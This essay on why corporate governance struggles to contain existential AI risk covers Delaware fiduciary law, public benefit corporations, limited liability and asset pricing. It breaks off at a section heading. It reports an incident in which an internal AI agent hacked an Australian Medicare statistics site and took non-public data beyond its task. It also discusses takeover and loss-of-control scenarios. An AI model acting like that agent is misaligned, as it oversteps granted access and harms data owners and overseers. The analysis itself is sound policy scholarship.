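# Why corporate governance struggles with existential risk even when managers are committed to the common good

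## How corporate governance works and what it is being asked to do

Corporate governance is the set of rules, duties and pressures that determine who controls a company and whose interests its decisions serve. Much of it exists because investors often do not run the businesses they fund, and the managers who do may be careless or dishonest with the investors' money. Some founders of AI companies believe the technology they are building carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They have designed unusual boards and charters to try to keep their own companies from causing either outcome.

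Whether that can work depends first on what corporate governance does in an ordinary company. The law of Delaware, a US state where many large companies incorporate, matters most here. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. They are two of the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models.

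### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders supply capital in exchange for shares, but they do not run the company. They elect a board of directors, and Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the company's business under the board's direction. The board hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers, who make the daily decisions. Directors therefore depend heavily on what managers tell them, and the statute protects a director who relies in good faith on a manager's report.

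The simplest tool of corporate governance is the election of directors. Under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders normally elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually also remove a director between elections without giving a reason. A company's charter, its founding document, can change how votes are allocated. At Meta, insiders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave Mark Zuckerberg majority control with 13.6% of the equity, according to the court opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). Customers and neighbours ordinarily have no vote.

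Directors also owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after another person's property. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Shareholders can enforce both in court, often through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Suits over carelessness rarely succeed. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts look for gross negligence, and that a charter may free directors from paying damages for breaches of care. A charter cannot remove that liability for disloyalty, which includes knowingly having the company break the law to make money.

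Judges also protect directors through the business judgment rule. If directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, a court will not ask whether their decision was wise. Will (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, defended the rule in the speech *Back to Basics* as a deliberate choice in favour of risk. Every significant business decision is a bet, and directors would stop making bets if they faced a lawsuit over each one they lost. Will wants boards to feel able to approve a "bet-the-company" acquisition, or to spend billions on a product that may never reach the market. Investors who own shares in many companies can accept this because one failure costs them little, but the reasoning assumes that nothing larger than the company is at stake.

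Pay, like votes, encourages managers to serve shareholders. Boards give executives large grants of shares so that they grow richer when the share price rises. Meta also requires its directors to hold stock worth at least $4 million if they are employees and $750,000 if they are not. The threat of a takeover adds to the pressure. If managers run a company badly, or give up profit for some other purpose, its shares may sell for less than they could be worth under someone else. An outsider can then offer shareholders a better price, buy control and install a new board. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have reason to raise profits before a bidder appears.

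The duty of oversight is the closest tool to a duty to prevent disaster. Delaware judges call it *Caremark*, after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to their attention, and must respond to its warnings. In the leading modern example, a shareholder sued over a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), the outbreak killed three people, forced the company to recall all its products and brought it close to bankruptcy. The shareholder alleged that the directors had no board-level system for monitoring the danger. The state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) concluded that boards must monitor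 whatever is "mission critical" to their business. But the law firm noted that an oversight claim remains "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* applies this duty to technology companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, with awards of $4.2 million and $1.8 million. The slides argue that such verdicts make user safety a mission-critical risk, which a board must then monitor. The argument is plausible, but it means that directors owe their shareholders attention to a harm only once it creates legal costs for the company. The slides also say the duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions," so a board that studies a danger carefully and then accepts it has probably complied.

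Nearly all of these tools make directors answer to shareholders. Shareholders vote, sue, and accept or refuse takeover bids, and share value largely determines managers' pay. Will defends this narrow focus on principle, arguing that other people's interests can be "a means, but not an end", because a board that could justify any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it would be accountable to no one. This is a problem for anyone who wants directors to answer to humanity at large, which cannot vote them out or agree on what it wants from them.

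### Harm to outsiders, and how law usually corrects it

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a company's dealings. Suppose a factory can save its shareholders $1 million by switching to a dirtier process that does $3 million of damage to its neighbours. The two groups together would be $2 million worse off, but nothing described so far would prevent the switch. A manager paid in shares would gain by making it, and shareholders who care only about their returns would have no reason to vote against it.

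Governments and courts normally correct this from outside the company. A regulator can forbid the dirty process, a legislature can impose what economists call a Pigouvian tax on it, or the neighbours can sue for their $3 million. Any tax above $1 million makes the switch unprofitable, and a tax of $3 million makes the company pay for the full damage. A tax or a damages award works only if somebody can estimate the harm and the company can pay for it.

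James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a lawsuit that corporate law itself requires Meta's directors to take into account the damage the company does to the rest of the economy. Institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and such investors typically hold stock across the whole economy. McRitchie reasoned that directors owe these shareholders loyalty, and that the shareholders lose on their other investments if Meta profits from such damage. He noted in his complaint that Meta's board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, while the company spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

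Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and he rejected the claim that Meta's board should have monitored the harm to shareholders' other holdings for the same reason. He also gave a practical reason why state corporate law was "the wrong tool for the job", which was that companies that disliked strict Delaware rules on externalities could incorporate in another state. Work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, which the opinion cites, shows that McRitchie's theory would have been an imperfect substitute for public rules anyway. An investor who owns every firm in an industry gains when they all cut output and raise prices, at the public's expense.

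Under the ruling, shareholders cannot compel a board to reduce externalities, but this does not mean a board is forbidden to do so voluntarily. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) makes this distinction. The business judgment rule protects directors who give up some profit to avoid harming outsiders, so long as shareholders go along with it. Will's speech takes a narrower view, under which a board may not knowingly sacrifice shareholder value for the environment. The difference is probably small in practice, because directors can nearly always describe a precaution as good for the company's long-term value, and a court that defers to their judgment will seldom contradict them. So managers who want to protect the public already have a good deal of legal freedom to do so. But no one has the power to make them use it, and shareholders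 who grow impatient can still replace the board.

### The public benefit corporation

Founders who want to write their purpose into the company's charter can form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and the benefit named in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

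The public benefit corporation form allows directors to do more for the public than it requires. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors balancing shareholders' financial interests against the public's meet their duties if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That test protects a board that turns down a profitable product for the public's sake, and very likely also protects a board that weighs the same interests and decides to release it. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

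Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* puts the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which the nonprofit controls, at roughly $130 billion. The stake is about 26% of the company, so at that valuation plaintiffs would need about $10 billion worth of shares to sue while OpenAI is unlisted. The statute also expressly provides that the public benefit provisions create no duty from directors to the people who are supposed to benefit. People whom the company endangers may have other claims against it, but they cannot sue to make the board honour its mission.

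Legal scholars have been sceptical for this reason. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports very little litigation over PBCs' purposes. It also notes the complaint that the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that considers outsiders' interests. A company can also give up the form, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it became a standard corporation after about a year as a Nevada PBC. Anthropic, a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI, a PBC since October 2025, have each added something stronger by giving another body power over who sits on the board. At Anthropic that body is a trust, and at OpenAI it is the nonprofit parent.

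### The argument that these tools are not enough

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The next month, the law professor Roberto Tallarita drew on the episode to argue in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that corporate governance is poorly equipped to contain existential risk from AI, because the pursuit of profit and capital overwhelms social commitments and because a board's authority may be of little use once an AI system is out of control. In a 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Matteo Gatti adds that Tallarita still wanted companies to keep experimenting, above all with ways to align safety with profit. But Tallarita, as quoted in Board Agenda, wrote that such experiments "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

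Spelled out in premises, and applied to a company whose managers sincerely want to prevent the harm, the argument runs:

1. **Existential harm removes what the tools depend on.** Lawsuits, dismissals and new regulations mostly follow damage, and they need surviving people and working institutions to carry them out.
2. **Profit does not reward preventing it.** Shareholders can lose no more than they own, while the benefit of prevention goes to everyone, most of whom will never pay the company for it.
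3. **Good intentions do not settle what to do.** Managers who all want humanity to survive can still disagree about how large the risk is, and about whether building the technology themselves makes it larger or smaller.
4. **Competition and capital wear commitments down.** A company that holds back may lose investors, staff and customers to one that does not.
5. **Control may fail when it is needed.** The people with the legal right to stop a project may find that others can carry it on without them, or that nobody can stop the system at all.

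Therefore corporate governance cannot be relied on to contain an existential risk, even where managers are committed to the common good.

If existential harm makes the tools of corporate governance ineffective and profit gives no reason for caution, then outside pressure will not make a company careful, and its conduct depends entirely on what its managers want. Any one of disagreement, competition or loss of control, if strong enough, would then defeat the managers' good intentions. Anyone who rejects the argument's conclusion has to show either that law and markets can restore the missing pressure or that a company can keep its commitments without it.

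## What separates an existential harm from a serious but survivable one

According to the argument's first premise, an existential harm takes away what the tools of governance depend on, so the definition of "existential" matters. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each one. A harm is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. Bostrom's examples of endurable harms include a stolen car (personal in scope), a national recession (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). His examples of terminal harms include a fatal car crash (personal) and genocide (local). A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal.

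Bostrom defined existential risks as those where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers some futures in which people survive. In what he calls a "crunch", human life goes on, but humankind can never develop into the far more capable civilisation he thinks it could become. Readers who do not share his picture of that civilisation can still accept that permanently losing most of what people could have achieved belongs in the same class as extinction.

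The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is awkward when the danger is AI because, taken literally, it could include machines. If thriving AI systems replaced every human being, that might not count as a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) refers to humanity instead, partly because AI companies describe their missions that way. The argument about corporate governance needs this version because the companies promise to protect people.

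A global catastrophe is existential only if humanity could not recover from it. Bostrom considers a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, extremely horrible but endurable. Cities hit in a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might never recover, but he thinks the exchange would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

A harm is survivable, however grave, if people and institutions remain afterwards to compensate, punish, learn and correct. Bostrom draws the line slightly differently. If a war destroyed every government and court, and humanity rebuilt them three centuries later, the disaster would be endurable in his sense, but the victims could never sue those responsible. Corporate governance can therefore fail even in disasters that humanity survives.

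### What governance needs after a harm

Most of the tools described so far either trigger a response to damage or make managers careful because they expect one. The listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, which led Delaware's Supreme Court to strengthen directors' duty of oversight, met all the conditions for such a response.

| What governance needs | Blue Bell, 2015 | An existential event |
|---|---|---|
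| Survivors who can sue or punish | Three people died, and a shareholder sued the directors | Nobody is left, or nobody with the power to enforce a judgment |
| A loss someone can pay | The company bore the cost, though it came close to bankruptcy | Nobody can pay or receive payment |
| Earlier cases to learn from | The court's 2019 ruling put other boards on notice | The first case is also the last |
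| Time to correct | The company recalled all its products | Nobody can reverse the harm |

The law already has ways to deal with victims who cannot sue for themselves. When someone dies, for example, relatives can usually bring a claim. But this works only if someone survives to bring the claim, and after extinction nobody would be left to do so.

The threat of damages fails to deter companies for a similar reason. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because there would be no chance of getting paid whether the bet was won or lost. A company that caused extinction would likewise never have to pay damages, so the prospect of an award cannot make it careful now. Companies already escape paying for much smaller disasters, since limited liability caps what their owners can lose. Executives do have their own lives to protect, but they would have that motive without any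 corporate governance, and a board can add little to it by threatening to cut their pay.

Bostrom stresses the need for learning most. He argues that people's habits and institutions for handling danger grew out of long experience with disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Bhopal gas leak. These were terrible for the people involved, but everyone else could learn from them. With an existential risk, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors".

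Some tools can be used before any harm occurs. A regulator can refuse a licence, shareholders can replace a board, and a board can decide not to release a product. If the danger develops slowly, there may be years in which to use these tools, but whoever uses them has to act on a forecast. Bostrom calls for foresight and a willingness to make the moral and economic sacrifices that prevention requires. For a company, this could mean abandoning a profitable project because of something that has never happened, and if the precaution works, nobody will be able to prove that it was necessary.

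### Five cases, from a hiring tool to a loss of control

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) grades the harms of AI by scale. Bad health advice to a single user is a small harm, mass disinformation and job loss are medium, and threats to humanity as a whole are existential. Three real cases and two hypothetical ones show where on such a scale corporate governance tools stop working.

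Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he claimed its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case about age. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that a federal judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. Workday denies responsibility, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in a November filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

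Every tool is available here. Applicants can sue, a court can put a figure on lost wages, other vendors can watch the result, and Workday can change its software. But they are slow. Three years after Mobley sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether applicants could sue as a group.

**A death after conversations with a chatbot.** KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that several families suing OpenAI in San Francisco are learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Money cannot restore what she lost, so compensation works only in part. Punishment, learning and correction all remain possible, and public authorities can pursue them too. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI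 over a range of allegedly illegal conduct. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations echo ones that Meta had recently settled, so the states were applying what they had learned from suing Meta.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

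OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

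OpenAI apologised. Australia's prime minister announced plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies, although ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Punishment was therefore doubtful, but learning and correction were under way within months. The 83-day delay did little damage because the agent had done little damage. If the agent had kept attacking other systems throughout that time, there would have been much more to repair.

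Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills five million people. Bostrom worried about engineered diseases well before current AI. He cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

By Bostrom's definition the imagined pandemic is endurable, as the Black Death was. Courts could try the terrorists, and legislatures could shut down the company that had built the model. Compensation would fail almost completely, because at $1 million per death it would total $5 trillion, ten times the value of OpenAI implied by its foundation's $130 billion stake. Governments would surely learn from the disaster, but only after five million people had died. McDonnell and Rozenshtein count AI-enabled weapons of mass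 destruction as existential threats, but only the very worst such weapons meet Bostrom's definition.

**Permanent loss of control over AI.** In one of Bostrom's scenarios, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person. In a milder version, people might survive, and courts might sit and shareholders vote as before. A judge could then order the developer to switch the system off, and the developer might want to obey, but neither could switch it off. None of the four needs in the table would be met.

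The Medicare agent and this imagined machine went wrong in the same way, by pursuing ordinary tasks through means nobody had approved. They differ in how much they could do and in whether people could still step in afterwards. A board therefore cannot tell from the type of fault alone whether the next failure will be survivable.

### How experts and Anthropic have drawn the line

Researchers often use the word "catastrophic" for harms far smaller than existential ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion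 in financial loss, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. One million people is about one in every 8,000 alive, and $100 billion is less than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth.

On average, the experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, followed by 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, but no risk's estimate fell below 5%.

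The Delphi figures are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and even 800 million is only about a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figures are also averages of opinion on a rough scale. The researchers acknowledge that some experts may have been thinking mainly of the financial threshold, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They also warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall probability, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The study is good evidence that experts take large disasters seriously, but most outcomes just over its threshold would leave courts and governments standing.

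The experts also rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave the most responsibility for addressing them to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. A company can survive these harms, which can only happen in a functioning society.

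Anthropic made its own distinction between everyday decisions and "extreme events" in 2023, when it announced the trust that helps choose its board. The company wrote that for most day-to-day decisions, public benefit was not at odds with commercial success, and the two were often "strongly synergistic". It reasoned that safety research requires frontier models, that commercial success helps pay for them, and that Anthropic can encourage a "race to the top" only if it remains a viable company. It adopted the special structure because of the potential for extreme events, and did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

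Anthropic justified the distinction by the size of the externalities. The larger a company's effects on the public, which has no contract to negotiate with the company, the less Anthropic expected standard corporate governance to serve the public's interests.

This division of work is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Anthropic gave no threshold for "extreme". Its example of a matter for the trust was making sure that leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully and secure them well, rather than putting speed to market above everything else. In practice, a company sets the balance between care and speed through hundreds of ordinary decisions about testing schedules, security budgets and launch dates. Trustees who wait for something that looks extreme may act only after these decisions have determined the outcome.

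### Harms that add up, and warnings that may not come

The usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, involves an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under her accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions, each survivable when it happens, gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

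She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too absorbed in their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

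Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic shows only that shocks now travel fast. Countries recovered from it, and her argument requires a permanent collapse. She also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Her story shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but gives little idea of how likely one is.

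If Kasirzadeh is right, ordinary governance matters more for existential risk than the first premise suggests, because every successful lawsuit over a biased or manipulative system would remove a little of the strain. Corporate governance would still have a gap, because a court can hold one company liable for the damage it did to particular people, but no company's board is responsible for the total. Each board can truthfully say that its company's contribution was small. She therefore wants a network of public bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation.

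People might also learn from near-misses what they cannot learn from an existential event. Bostrom notes that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the chance of an impact large enough to wipe out a species. The Medicare breach may be similarly useful as a small, mostly harmless example of an agent exceeding its instructions, and it led to plans for new legislation in Australia. But a near-miss helps only if someone notices it and tells others, and OpenAI found this one by searching old records. A company that has seen many such incidents end harmlessly may also wrongly conclude that they always will.

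Bostrom writes that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on the probabilities as they understand them at the time. No smaller accident could have settled the question beforehand. A board deciding whether to train a more powerful AI system may likewise have seen no warning and be unable to tell whether a real danger would have produced one.

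### The objection from present harms

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Different groups have often held these two concerns. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Legislators and regulators have limited time, so if they accept Hinton's ranking, they may well neglect discrimination and surveillance.

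Kasirzadeh replies that the two concerns overlap. If present harms can build up into an existential one, reducing them is part of preventing extinction, and methods from one field can help the other. Her example is techniques for explaining an AI system's decisions, which researchers first developed to address social harms and have since extended to existential risk. The experts in the Delphi study did not split clearly between the camps either. When asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 22.1% included disinformation.

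However, her reply depends on the accumulative hypothesis, and it makes present harms sound important mainly for what they might lead to. A person whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job has a good complaint even if civilisation is in no danger. A better answer to the critics is that the two kinds of harm need different tools. Lawsuits, fines and settlements already work, if slowly, on discrimination and dangerous products. Taking extinction seriously gives lawmakers a reason to add tools that can be used before anyone is harmed, without giving up the existing ones.

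## Why profit and share prices leave out the worst outcomes

Companies often prevent harm without being forced to by a court or regulator. A chemical firm installs sprinklers because a fire would destroy its own plant, and an airline maintains its engines partly because a crash could ruin it. If the same motive worked for existential risk, it would matter less that nobody could sue afterwards. Whether it works depends on how much of the loss the company's owners would bear, and that amount is limited.

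### How much a company can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. If a court orders a company to pay its victims $100 million and it has only $60 million in assets, the victims cannot collect the remaining $40 million from the shareholders' houses or savings. This protection lets people invest in businesses they have no time to supervise, but it also means that owners pay nothing extra for harm that exceeds the company's assets.

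A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court rules it owes. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it were a $30,000 one. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it is not worth the risks, and then spend too little on running it safely.

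Shavell's model makes the second mistake precise. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *L* the loss if one happens, and *y* the company's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A company that must pay for any accident it causes but owns less than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, if it cares only about its average result. If it owns $1 trillion and could cause a loss of $10 trillion, it will stop spending on safety once another dollar would prevent less than $10 of expected harm, although society gains from every dollar that prevents more than $1.

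An example shows the first mistake, taking on the wrong project altogether. A company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster and adding nothing. The project's expected gain, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is $99 billion. The table assumes that courts make the company pay for as much of the harm as it can afford.

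| Harm if disaster strikes | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the company | Company's expected net gain | Society's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $98.5 billion | $98.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $89 billion | –$1 billion |
| Extinction | About $800 trillion | At most $10 billion | At least $89 billion | About –$800 trillion |

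With a $50 billion harm, the company pays for all of the damage, so its interests match society's. With a $10 trillion harm, it can pay only a tenth, so the project is worthwhile for the company but not for society. The figure for extinction multiplies 8 billion lives by $10 million each, roughly what US agencies use when deciding how much to spend to prevent a death. This is not a serious estimate of what humanity is worth, and it leaves out everyone not yet born. But the exact figure hardly matters, because the project is a bad bet for society at any harm above $9.9 trillion.

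The company's expected cost stops rising once the harm reaches $1 trillion. It would pay at most $11 billion to remove the danger of the $10 trillion disaster, because doing so would save it $10 billion in expected losses and restore $1 billion in expected profit. Society should be willing to pay up to $101 billion. The company would turn down a $20 billion safety programme even though it would be an excellent investment for the public.

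Shavell found the problem milder where courts hold a company liable only for carelessness. Proper care then frees the company from liability completely, rather than making it less likely, so even a company that could not cover the whole loss may find full care worthwhile. This works only if courts know what proper care is, which is hard to say for a technology that changes every few months. The rule also gives a company no reason to abandon a project that is too dangerous even when done carefully, since a careful company would owe nothing.

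A company also has little reason to insure itself against harm it could never pay for. If it bought cover for the full $10 trillion, nine-tenths of a fair premium would go towards losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Lawmakers can require insurance or minimum assets, which Shavell (2005) analysed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and courts can add punitive damages. But requiring insurance only works if insurers can provide it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

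### Why no asset pays for preventing extinction

Even the $10 billion in the table's last row probably overstates how strongly markets would discourage a company from risking extinction. A share is a claim on future profits, and after extinction nobody would be left to collect them. Nobody would be left to use bonds, bank deposits or gold either.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains how asset prices can leave out futures in which everyone dies. An asset's price reflects what it will pay in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is and how much investors would value money in it. If investors place no value on payments made after everyone is dead, those futures get a weight of zero. The relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date then depends only on the futures in which people survive.

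Suppose a company's project has a 99% chance of raising the value of its shares by 10% and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes them worthless. We can measure the project's effect by comparing the shares with a safe government bond, ignoring the extra return investors demand for ordinary risk. If the disaster would bankrupt the company but leave the rest of the economy intact, the bond pays in every future and the shares pay in 99% of them. The project then multiplies the shares' value relative to the bond by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, a gain of 8.9%. If the disaster would kill everyone, the bond also pays in only 99% of futures, so the factor is (0.99 × 1.1) ÷ 0.99 = 1.1. The shares gain the full 10%, as they would if the project were perfectly safe. Measured against other assets, a company therefore loses more value by risking its own bankruptcy than by risking human extinction.

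Investors who feared extinction could still pay less for the shares, because they would rather sell and spend while they can. But they would have the same reason to sell every other long-lived asset, so the share prices of careful companies would fall along with those of reckless ones. If the company spent $5 billion to remove the danger, it would bear the whole cost, while nearly everyone's investments would rise in value by about 1%. Its shares would therefore fall relative to those of a rival that had spent nothing.

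Speculators often correct prices that ignore bad news. Someone who suspects a company of fraud can sell borrowed shares and buy them back for less after the scandal. Nobody can profit from extinction this way, because nobody would be left to collect. The nearest workable bet is an ordinary loan, in which the pessimist takes money now and repays it with interest if the world is still here in thirty years. The pessimist can spend the money sooner, but nobody earns anything by making the world safer.

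### What interest rates reveal about the danger

If enough people expected extinction, their borrowing should push interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this idea to study what investors believe about AI. People have less reason to save if they think they may soon be dead, or if they expect AI to make them rich, since they would then need the money less. Under standard theory, both beliefs raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

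A simplified textbook formula includes both effects: *r ≈ ρ + δ + γg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If that risk were spread evenly over the next twenty years, and investors shared his view, it alone would add roughly 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points to long-term rates.

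In the essay behind their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either AI that transforms the world is unlikely to arrive for decades, or financial markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come. Someone who trusts markets will find the first explanation more natural, but low rates cannot prove it, and later work has made the rates harder to interpret.

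Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that buyers of the bonds earn, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but the formula predicts higher yields for either a boom or a catastrophe.

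Under a simple model, the average release lowered either investors' expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. It would be strange if faster AI progress had reassured investors about extinction. A change in that probability also could not be the only cause of the price movements, because ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, and extinction would wipe out both. Andrews and Farboodi mention other possible causes, such as that AI may shift wealth towards households that save more, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They conclude that their data cannot show which explanation is right.

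The economist Caleb Maresca has also built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he advises caution about using bond yields to infer what markets expect from AI. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that investors expect no catastrophe. High rates would not help a board much either, because the board could not tell whether investors expected riches or death, or which company they held responsible.

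### What Anthropic told its investors

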